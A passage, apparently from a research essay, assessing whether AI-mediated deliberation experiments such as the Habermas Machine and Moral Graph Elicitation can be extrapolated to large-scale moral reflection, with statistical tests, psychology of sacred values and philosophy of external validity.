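| Encourage national pride | 42% agree | 57% agree | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% agree | 85% agree | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% agree | 80% agree | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
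| Free childcare for all from birth | 33% disagree | 41% disagree | Not significant (P = 0.16) |
| Brexit | No change | No change | None |
| The retirement age; the value of the internet | – | – | None |

Support for easier asylum and for national pride rose from well under half to just over half. A simple drift toward the initial majority can't easily explain this, unless many people began as neutral. Easier asylum also appeals more to the left and national pride more to the right, and a mediator with a crude political bias would probably have favoured one side more consistently.

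Five significant results out of nine are still a weak basis for a general claim. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one false positive in roughly one of every three such assemblies. A standard correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 9, or about 0.006. The results for prisons and asylum easily meet this threshold, but the three marginal results might not.

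There is also the uncertainty that comes from having only nine questions. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true share of questions that would show a shared shift:

`( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )`

With *p* = 5/9, *n* = 9 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval for the true share of all questions runs from about 27% to 81%. Counting only the two strong results gives 6% to 55%. Both calculations assume that the researchers drew the nine questions at random, which they didn't, so the real uncertainty about other questions is larger.

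The share also depends on the number of participants, because a small shift becomes detectable if enough people answer. On childcare, the average rating moved 0.19 points away from the proposal, with a standard error of 0.13. The data are compatible both with no move and with a move of about 0.45 points, which would be nearly as large as the one on asylum (0.51).

Brexit may be the most informative of the nine questions for anyone interested in harder ones. Tessler and colleagues mention it as an issue where one would expect entrenchment, and opinion on it did not move. Britons may have already heard the arguments many times, in which case about 15 minutes of mediation had little to add and the lack of movement is no failure. Or their positions on Brexit may have become part of their identity, so they weren't really open to arguments about it. These explanations lead to opposite predictions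 about a moral question that nobody has debated yet, and one result isn't enough to decide between them.

Using the same nine questions in every group allowed comparisons between groups but limited how far the findings generalize to other questions. A larger study could avoid this trade-off by giving each of 50 questions to 20 groups.

### Three prompts in Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues intended their three prompts to be divisive, but they let participants choose among them. Someone who found abortion too painful to discuss, or was outraged at the idea of discussing it with a chatbot, could choose the prompt about the child's homework instead. The values collected on abortion therefore come from people who were willing to discuss it with a chatbot. Researchers could avoid this by assigning prompts at random and recording how many people decline.

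The prompts are also about how a chatbot should respond to someone, which is easier to agree on than the underlying issue. Two people who would vote for opposite abortion laws might both want a chatbot to be patient with a frightened girl and to help her find people she trusts. That agreement is useful to the chatbot's developer, but the two people still disagree about the law as much as before.

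The method deals with conflicts between values in four ways. The interview replaces slogans with more personal values. If two values still clash, they may apply in different contexts. If they apply in the same context, participants may accept a third value that balances them. If none of these approaches works, the researchers leave the conflict out of the graph and make no recommendation, which they say happens about 4% of the time.

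Each step is reasonable, but the 4% counts only what remains after the interviews have turned the most divisive statements into something else, so it doesn't estimate how much moral disagreement is impossible to resolve. The researchers define a statement as ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, and they designed the interview to get past such statements. Setting them aside matters little for a chatbot that advises parents. But a very powerful AI might have to help settle what the political arrangements should be, and those statements would then be the ones that mattered.

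### What the 38% comparison can show

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the values they collected generalize, mainly because participants endorsed cards from other scenarios as often as cards from their own scenario, about 38% of the time. That could mean that the cards apply broadly or that they are generic. All three scenarios involve a conversation, so a card that recommends listening with care would do well in any of them.

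The equal percentages are less surprising given how the researchers picked the cards. For each participant, they took 12 popular cards and 12 recent ones, then showed the six whose text most closely resembled the participant's own value. A card from another scenario therefore appeared only if it was already similar to something the participant had said. For example, a parent would probably not have seen an abortion card that made no sense for homework.

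Participants rejected more than 60% of the cards, so they weren't approving of everything. To tell whether a card is broad or just vague, researchers could give people the card, a new situation and two possible chatbot replies, and ask which reply follows the card better. If people mostly agree, the card gives guidance in a situation it wasn't written for. If they split evenly, it is too vague to direct a chatbot, let alone anything more powerful. The test should also include cards picked at random and situations unrelated to giving advice.

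### In defence of easy questions

Researchers have good reasons to start with mild questions. They owe participants some protection, particularly people who signed up for an hour of paid work and didn't expect to read that their religion is evil. Tessler and colleagues also point out that their system can't moderate a discussion and may write something harmful if it receives harmful opinions, and they present their choice of questions as a safeguard.

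It also makes sense to try a new method on questions where it has a fair chance of working. If a mediator couldn't help strangers agree about speed limits, there would be little reason to test it on abortion. But success on easy questions is only weak evidence that mediation works on hard ones, even though failure would have been strong evidence that it doesn't.

The case for vetting questions is weaker now that the basic method works. Because the Habermas Machine keeps participants' paragraphs private, one member's abuse is less likely to reach the others than in an open chat. Researchers could tell people the subject in advance, let them decline without losing their fee, and have a person check statements on the most sensitive questions before anyone else reads them. This would cost more, but only for a few groups.

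### Moral conviction and sacred values

Psychological research on moral conviction gives some reason to expect that harder questions would produce different results. Moral conviction is the sense that one's position on an issue follows from basic beliefs about right and wrong rather than from taste or convention. A person can oppose a new bypass as firmly as the death penalty, yet feel that only the death penalty is a moral matter.

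In 2005 Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that people with stronger moral convictions wanted to keep a greater distance from those who disagreed with them, even after the researchers accounted for other measures of attitude strength. In discussion groups, members who disagreed about an issue on which they had strong moral convictions showed less goodwill, cooperated less and found it harder to come up with a procedure for resolving the disagreement.

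That last finding is awkward for advocates of reflection, who hope that people can agree on a procedure while they still disagree about the answer. If it applies more widely, agreement on procedure may be hardest to reach on the questions where it matters most. An AI mediator might help, since people who never meet have fewer chances to annoy one another. But the Habermas Machine's participants didn't have to agree on a procedure, because the researchers had chosen it.

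Philip Tetlock studied sacred values, which people refuse to trade off against money or convenience. In an experiment he published with colleagues in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a child or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the child. If he had to choose between the lives of two children, they approved of his taking longer. On some questions, then, people may object to deliberation itself, and a mediator may offend them even by politely inviting them to consider both sides.

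Tetlock also argued that people often accept a forbidden trade-off once somebody redescribes it, for example as a tragic choice between two lives. A mediator that tries many wordings and picks the one with the highest predicted approval could easily find such descriptions. Group agreement on a sacred question might then rise without anyone reconsidering the value at issue. Hard questions could therefore make the mediator look worse or better than it is, depending on how readily a new description changes people's answers.

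Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested possible peace deals on Israeli settlers and Palestinians in experiments published in 2007. Some participants regarded the disputed issue, such as land or the right of refugees to return, as sacred. When the researchers added a material benefit to the deal, these participants became more opposed to it and more supportive of violence. When the other side instead made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values, opposition fell. A mediator that proposes a midpoint between the two sides' demands might therefore make such a conflict worse, and one that suggests an apology might help.

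None of these experiments involved AI, so they give reason to expect difficulties but don't show that an AI mediator couldn't overcome them. The joint statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders show that AI-assisted agreement is possible in a conflict involving many sacred values, though people who regard any concession as betrayal probably wouldn't have taken part.

### The moral status of AI and the division of power

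Two subjects that a powerful AI might raise are very different from food taxes. One is the moral status of AI systems, meaning whether what happens to them matters for their own sake. Suppose half of a group believes that deleting an AI system can wrong it, and the other half thinks it is no different from deleting a spreadsheet. A mediator could suggest that developers be cautious until they know more, and everyone might agree. That would be an adequate policy for the next few years, but it would not settle whether a million copies of a system should get a million votes, and one side has to lose a great deal on that question.

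The AI mediator would also be writing about the standing of systems like itself. Participants would have reason to doubt even fair drafts, and the developer's business might depend on the answer. Researchers could have human mediators write statements on the same question and compare the groups' final positions. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do poorly in situations wildly different from any that people have faced. People have long experience with abortion and disobedient children, but there is so far no agreed case of an artificial mind with interests of its own.

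The other subject is the division of power, including who controls the most capable systems and who can veto their use. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited here, since they expect some questions to be basically about who wins and who loses, with no balancing value. For these, they suggest giving people separate personalised models or falling back on something like a vote. Separate models work when people want different advice from a chatbot, but two countries can't each have their own answer to who commands a single AI system. A vote requires prior agreement on who gets to vote, and that may also be in dispute.

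A mediator could still be useful here without bringing anyone's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that common ground can be a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They also suggest that AI might handle only the first phase of multilateral negotiations, leaving the details of higher-stakes agreements to existing methods. An accurate description of a disagreement about power would be an achievement, but a measure of group agreement would show no progress. Researchers who move on to such questions will need another measure, such as whether each side can describe the other's position in terms the other accepts.

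### Choosing and comparing harder questions

Researchers could also let other people choose the questions. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) looked at a related problem in events where participants propose questions for a panel of experts, but there is time for only a few. When tested on records of past events, algorithms generally produced sets of questions that represented the participants better than those picked by human moderators. Some of the algorithms selected from the participants' own questions and others used a language model to write new ones, but neither approach was always better. A deliberation study could collect topics from the public in the same way, draw from them at random, and publish a list of any that the researchers removed for safety.

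A first check could use existing data to test whether group agreement rose less on the questions that people rated as more important. Participants rated the importance of each question before and after each Habermas Machine session, and the team has published the questions and the data from its evaluations. Future studies should ask about moral conviction as well as importance, because people can think the minimum wage very important and still be happy to bargain over it.

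## Theoretical arguments about extrapolation

Researchers could fill some gaps in the evidence by asking better questions, running longer sessions or making decisions binding. Some critics doubt that we could learn much about large-scale reflection from any number of such experiments. They argue that the experiments don't involve deliberation, that extrapolation is circular, or that nobody could recognise the right result of reflection. Others accept that the experiments have some value but think we learn much from them only when they fail.

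### Whether private, mediated exchange is deliberation

Deliberative democracy is the theory that political decisions are legitimate when free and equal citizens have argued them out in public. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández says that the Habermas Machine leaves out the argument. Participants work alone and never have to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. The software then looks for the text that best satisfies the preferences they arrived with, whereas deliberation should help them work out what to prefer.

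Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers misread Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher they named the machine after. On his reading, Habermas holds that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but needn't reach it, and that the topic, the procedure and any agreement all stay open to challenge. In the experiments, the researchers set the topic and procedure in advance.

Parts of this critique go too far. Palomo Hernández accuses the designers of a utilitarian idea of fairness, but that charge fits the 2022 version of the system, which added up predicted approval, better than the later one, which combines rankings. He also says the machine has failed if it doesn't produce agreement, but its statements can describe a disagreement, and the minority side grew in at least a fifth of rounds. The complaint about fixed procedures matters more for reflection. People reflecting for centuries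 would need some way to change the rules, and no experiment has given participants that power.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people who sit alone in pods and make policy by talking only to the machine. He doubts that this counts as deliberation, because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind an opposing view. He also points out that the researchers didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Without those measurements, we can't tell whether the machine eased a conflict or produced wording that hid it.

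Deliberation of any kind may also be a poor model of politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises deliberative approaches for tending to ignore the competition for power between organised factions. Adding face-to-face conversation to the experiments wouldn't answer this objection, because a group of five strangers still wouldn't be an organised faction.

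The designers, Tessler and colleagues, reply in their 2026 paper that common ground need not mean consensus. They take the term from linguistics, where it covers whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't believe it. Members of a group may also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, which Tessler and colleagues call "settled disagreement" in their original article.

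This is a good defence of the machine as a political tool, since people often need a text they can all accept. But it makes endorsement less useful as evidence of what people value. If someone accepts a statement only for the purposes of the conversation, an AI would be wrong to treat it as their considered value. The objection doesn't apply to the rise in group agreement, because participants were rating their own positions on the issue, not the statement.

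Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may lose some trust and empathy between participants. They regard it as an open question whether a good proposal, or people's lasting acceptance of it, depends on such bonds. In surveys after the sessions, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. That is reassuring, but it doesn't answer Sætra's question about how they felt about each other. Researchers could find out by asking people before and after a session how much they respect those who disagree with them.

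Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different problem in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suspect that participants judged the machine's statements partly by how objective they thought the machine was, and that this trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. Researchers could test this by showing people the same statement credited to an AI, a human mediator or nobody. People could also be biased against the machine, since the Germans in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey expected AI-run deliberation to be worse.

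### Why the label matters for extrapolation

Whether we call the procedure "deliberation" matters even if it works. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) argue in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* that even a perfectly run randomized experiment lets us deduce only that something in the treatment affected something in the outcome. They argue that we need further assumptions to say what caused what and where else the effect would occur.

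They write a general causal claim as "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β the effect and γ the conditions. In their hypothetical example, a laboratory sends reminder postcards to people called for jury service in Riverside County, California. Half of the cards threaten fines or prison, and these raise attendance by 10%. The laboratory announces that enforcement messages cause people to turn up, then repeats the experiment in richer Orange County and finds no effect. Its claim could be wrong about the cause, the effect or the conditions, and so could the claim that AI mediation causes people's values to converge.

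| Part of the claim | How the postcard claim could be false | How the mediation claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The cause (α) | The threatening card worked because its text was longer | Any shared draft by someone who had heard everyone would have worked, with or without AI |
| "Causes" | People who already planned to attend got more of the threatening cards | The comparison groups, which the researchers recruited separately, differed from the start |
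| The effect (β) | The court counted excused absences as attendance | People became readier to tick "agree", but their values stayed the same |
| The conditions (γ) | The cards work in one county but not in the next | Mediation works for an hour when nothing depends on it |

A city council that runs the same software, with the same instructions, for similar groups of five can expect similar results because it is copying the whole process. It doesn't need to know which part produces the results, so whether the process is called "deliberation" doesn't matter. Large-scale reflection would change almost every part, so its planners need to know which parts they must keep. If the effect comes from a shared draft, they could replace the AI with something they trust more. If it comes from privacy, a public version might lose the effect entirely. Esterling and colleagues therefore have the stronger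 argument here, and the theorists' objection to the word "deliberation" has practical consequences.

### The extrapolator's circle

Even if researchers identified the active ingredient, they would still have to show that it works in the target. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To extrapolate from a study, we must know that the target resembles it in whatever makes the treatment work. But if we already know that much about the target, we seem to know what the treatment would do there, which would make the study unnecessary.

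He thought researchers could escape it by learning each step by which a cause produces its effect in the study, and then examining only the steps where the target is likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Toxicologists couldn't feed it to people to see which animal was the better guide, but they could compare how the three species break it down, and on that evidence people resemble rats more than mice. The comparison required some knowledge of people, but much less than knowing whether aflatoxin gives them liver cancer.

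For AI mediation, the steps might be as follows:

1. People write down what they really think.
2. The mediator's statement reflects what they wrote.
3. People read the statement and recognise their own concerns in it.
4. They reconsider their position.

Researchers could examine some of these in conditions closer to the target without carrying out the whole reflection. For example, they could collect opinions from a thousand people before a binding local vote and check whether a model's summary invents or omits any. If it does, they have found a likely point of failure without having to wait for those people to reach agreement.

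But this method needs a known mechanism, and so far researchers have only guessed at why group agreement rises. Some targets also can't be observed. Toxicologists had human liver tissue, but nobody can sample how people will write to an AI mediator in two hundred years. The circle is therefore a weak objection to extrapolating to next year's town meeting but a strong one to extrapolating to a reflection that lasts for centuries.

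Such a comparison should look for what the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls support factors, the other conditions a cause usually needs to produce its effect. A match, for example, lights only if there is oxygen. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie discuss a Tennessee experiment in which smaller classes raised pupils' test scores. California then cut class sizes across the state, with disappointing results. It had to hire large numbers of teachers quickly, many of them underqualified, and use rooms that schools had needed for other things. Tennessee's experiment had enough teachers and rooms, so its results didn't show how much they mattered.

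In the simplest version, a treatment has an effect of *a* where all its support factors are present and no effect elsewhere. If *s* is the share of groups that have them, then:

`average effect = a × s`

Suppose mediation raises group agreement by 10 points when members write candidly and nobody has organised them beforehand, and has no effect otherwise. If 80% of the groups in a study meet these conditions, the average rise is 8 points. If only 10% meet them once the decision is important enough to attract lobbyists, the average rise is 1 point, even though mediation works exactly as before in those groups. Random assignment gives a good estimate of the average rise in the study, but does not show separately how large the effect is in groups that meet the conditions and what share of groups meet them. Planners would need both figures, along with an estimate of that share in the target setting.

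### The missing standard of correctness

Idealized reflection concerns what people would conclude with more knowledge, more time and fewer errors. Nobody can observe that conclusion the way they can observe who recovered in a drug trial or whether a forecast event happened. An experiment can therefore show that a procedure changed people's values, but not whether it moved them closer to the values they would hold after such reflection.

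In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the view that what is good for a person to pursue depends on what an idealized version of that person would want. A person can be idealized in many ways, and the resulting versions may want different things. One might read philosophy alone for a thousand years, while another talks to friends or has a thousand new experiences. Carlsmith doubts that any fact independent of the person's own attitudes determines which version she should defer to. If he is right, the correct answer may be partly something she has to choose, in which case no experiment could discover it.

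Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) contains a partial reply, although it came earlier and is about debate between AI systems. Until AI systems are good enough to debate, Irving and Askell propose studying debates between two human experts, with a judge who doesn't know the subject. If researchers pick questions with known answers, they can count how often the judge is right.

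Julian Michael and colleagues later ran such a test in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters had read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. So experiments with people can show that one procedure leads to true answers more often than another. To apply the result to values, we have to make a further extrapolation that nobody can check directly, which is that a procedure that works on facts in a story also works on questions with no known answer. Still, if a procedure did poorly on factual questions, that would be a serious reason to doubt it on questions about values.

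Researchers can run some checks on a procedure without knowing which values are correct. For example, a procedure shouldn't lead people to different values just because they heard the same arguments in a different order. Suppose researchers randomly vary the order, and 70% of people end up supporting a proposal in one version and 45% in the other. Then at least 25% of people would reach a different conclusion if they heard the arguments in the other order. A procedure can pass this check and still be wrong, since an error that affects both versions equally would not show up. But repeated failures would show that the procedure's output depends on arbitrary choices.

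Carlsmith argues that different idealizations could diverge. How far they diverge is partly an empirical question, which the same kind of experiment can help answer. If people who reflect alone, with friends and with a chatbot reach much the same conclusions, the choice between procedures matters less. If their conclusions differ widely, anyone who favours one procedure has to defend it with more than the popularity of its results. Short studies can provide only weak evidence, because procedures that lead to similar conclusions after an hour might lead to different ones later.

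Klingefjord and colleagues' plan to have people check a superintelligence's additions to the moral graph has the same difficulty. There is no list of correct "wiser than" links, so the check depends on whether people can recognise a bad one. Researchers could test this by planting stories in which a character becomes "wiser" only because of a false factual claim, and counting how many participants object. A low detection rate would show that the human check is already too weak. A high rate would support the plan only modestly, because future systems might make subtler mistakes.

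### When failure tells more than success

We learn more about a procedure when it fails under easy conditions than when it succeeds under them. The planted stories illustrate this, and it also applies to mild questions. Some political scientists use similar reasoning to choose case studies. If a theory fails where it should have done best, that is strong evidence against it, while success where it should have done worst is some evidence for it.

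In a hypothetical set of 100 procedures, 20 would work under hard conditions. Those 20 pass an easy test, and so do 40 of the other 80.

| | Pass the easy test | Fail the easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Would work under hard conditions | 20 | 0 |
| Would not | 40 | 40 |

Before the test, a procedure has a 20% chance of working under hard conditions. Passing raises that chance to 20 in 60, or 33%, and failing lowers it to zero.

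The whole argument depends on the zero in the table, which means that no good procedure fails the easy test, and low stakes could change that. Suppose participants with nothing at stake skim the mediator's statements, so that half of the 20 good procedures fail. If the other 80 procedures do as before, 10 of the 50 that pass are good, and so are 10 of the 50 that fail. A procedure then has a 20% chance of being good whether it passes or fails, so the test result gives no evidence about whether it is good.

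The large bonuses in Nairobi did little to reduce students' mistakes, which suggests that carelessness would rarely make a good procedure fail. But the students were solving puzzles, and someone who spends more time on a group statement might notice a concession she would otherwise have missed.

A procedure can also fail because conditions are so easy that it isn't needed. For example, Parisi and colleagues' facilitators worked with groups that could almost reach consensus without them. Li and colleagues' reflection chatbot would have looked useless in a study where all the participants agreed from the start.

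The existing experiments are easier than large-scale reflection in some ways and harder in others. Mild questions and low stakes make agreement easier, but having only 15 minutes and no expert information makes learning harder. The lack of movement on Brexit, for example, is weak evidence about what a year of study would do. Failure in an experiment is more informative than success only if the experiment is easier than large-scale reflection in every way that matters and participants try as hard as they would in large-scale reflection.

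Evidence from hard conditions would be more informative, but there is little of it. The evidence from Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders probably comes closest, though they were already committed to working with the other side. Tessler and colleagues list as an open question whether people would deliberate in good faith "in the presence of genuine political stakes".

### Deliberate variation and the sign-generalization test

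Researchers can replace some of this argument with data by deliberately varying the conditions and checking whether the effect keeps the same sign. Egami and Hartman, building on work by Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller, provide a test of whether the effect has the expected sign in at least *r* of *K* variations.

For each variation, the researcher calculates a one-sided p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strongly in the expected direction if there were no effect. She sorts these from smallest to largest, p_(1) to p_(K), and adjusts them:

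`p̃_(1) = K × p_(1)`

`p̃_(r) = max{ p̃_(r−1), (K − r + 1) × p_(r) }` for r = 2, …, K

If p̃_(r) is below 0.05, she can conclude that the effect has the expected sign in at least *r* variations. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) describes the idea behind the adjustment, which is to ignore the r − 1 smallest p-values and test for any effect among the rest. This version multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number remaining, which guards against picking out a lucky result. The maximum ensures that a stronger claim never gets a smaller p-value than a weaker one.

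Egami and Hartman apply the test to Martin Bisgaard's survey experiments in the United States and Denmark, which examined whether voters credit the government for good economic news or blame it for bad. Theory predicts effects of opposite sign for the government's supporters and opponents. The four experiments each measured several outcomes, giving 12 estimates for each group. The test supported the predicted sign in 11 of the 12 estimates for opponents and 8 of the 12 for supporters.

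Another example is the rise in group agreement in the Habermas Machine's three main cohorts, for which Tessler and colleagues report two-sided P values of less than 0.001, less than 0.001 and 0.0023. All three changes were in the expected direction, so halving these P values gives the one-sided values. The t statistics for the first two cohorts, 4.5 and 6.2, put their one-sided values below 0.00001.

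| Claim | Cohort that supplies the p-value | One-sided p | Multiply by | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rose in at least 1 of 3 | Second | < 0.00001 | 3 | < 0.00003 |
| Agreement rose in at least 2 of 3 | First | < 0.00001 | 2 | < 0.00003 |
| Agreement rose in all 3 | Third | 0.00115 | 1 | 0.00115 |

Even the strongest claim passes easily. But these p-values are for changes from before a session to after it, so they don't show that the AI caused the rise. A proper version would use the difference from a randomized comparison group in each cohort.

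The test also cannot show whether the result depends on conditions that all three cohorts shared. In every cohort, people in Britain spent about an hour deliberating in groups of around five on questions that the researchers had vetted. No decision was at stake, and participants gave their final ratings in the same session. If group agreement rises only when nothing is at stake, all three cohorts would still show a rise.

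Egami and Hartman explain that extending the result to the target requires assuming that the effect there lies between the smallest and largest effects among the variations. This is plausible for some targets. For example, they suggest that Germany might fall between Bisgaard's two countries, since it resembles Denmark in its politics and the United States in its economic power. In the three cohorts, the estimated rises range from 5.9 to 9.3 points. Applying the test to a worldwide reflection on what AI should value would require arguing that the rise there would fall within about that range, and there is no reason to think it would.

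Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, warn against widening the range by adding other teams' experiments. They show that comparing the signs of two studies' results is informative about external validity only if the studies measure the same thing in the same way and compare the same treatments. Otherwise, a difference between the results may come from differences in their designs. Adding more studies reduces random error but can make this problem worse.

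Each AI experiment had its own kind of comparison group and its own measure of convergence. If one found a positive effect and another found none, we couldn't tell whether the difference came from the mediation or the comparison.

A single coordinated experiment would avoid much of this. Researchers could combine two levels of stakes, two session lengths and two kinds of question, giving eight sets of conditions. In each, they would randomly assign groups to an AI mediator or to an ordinary discussion of the same length, and measure group agreement the same way.

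This would take many participants, but not an absurd number. Suppose the true effect is 8 points everywhere, and the change in agreement has a standard deviation of 32 points between discussions, as it seems to have had in the Habermas Machine study. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect in one set of conditions, researchers would need about 200 discussions with the mediator and 200 without. If each group of five holds three roughly independent discussions, that takes about 660 people, or 5,300 for all eight sets, slightly fewer than took part in the whole Habermas Machine study. The chance of detecting the effect in all eight sets would be only 0.8⁸, or 17%. Raising that to about 80% would take around 11,000 people. Researchers could instead settle for a weaker claim, such as that the effect has the expected sign in at least six of the eight.

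A consistently positive effect would support using the mediator for decisions whose conditions lie between the easiest and hardest tested, such as a school board's choice of timetable. If the effect shrank as the stakes rose, researchers could fit a curve and extend it beyond the highest stakes tested. But the result would depend on the shape of the curve they chose, and data from moderate stakes can't show whether the effect levels off at a small positive value or eventually turns negative.
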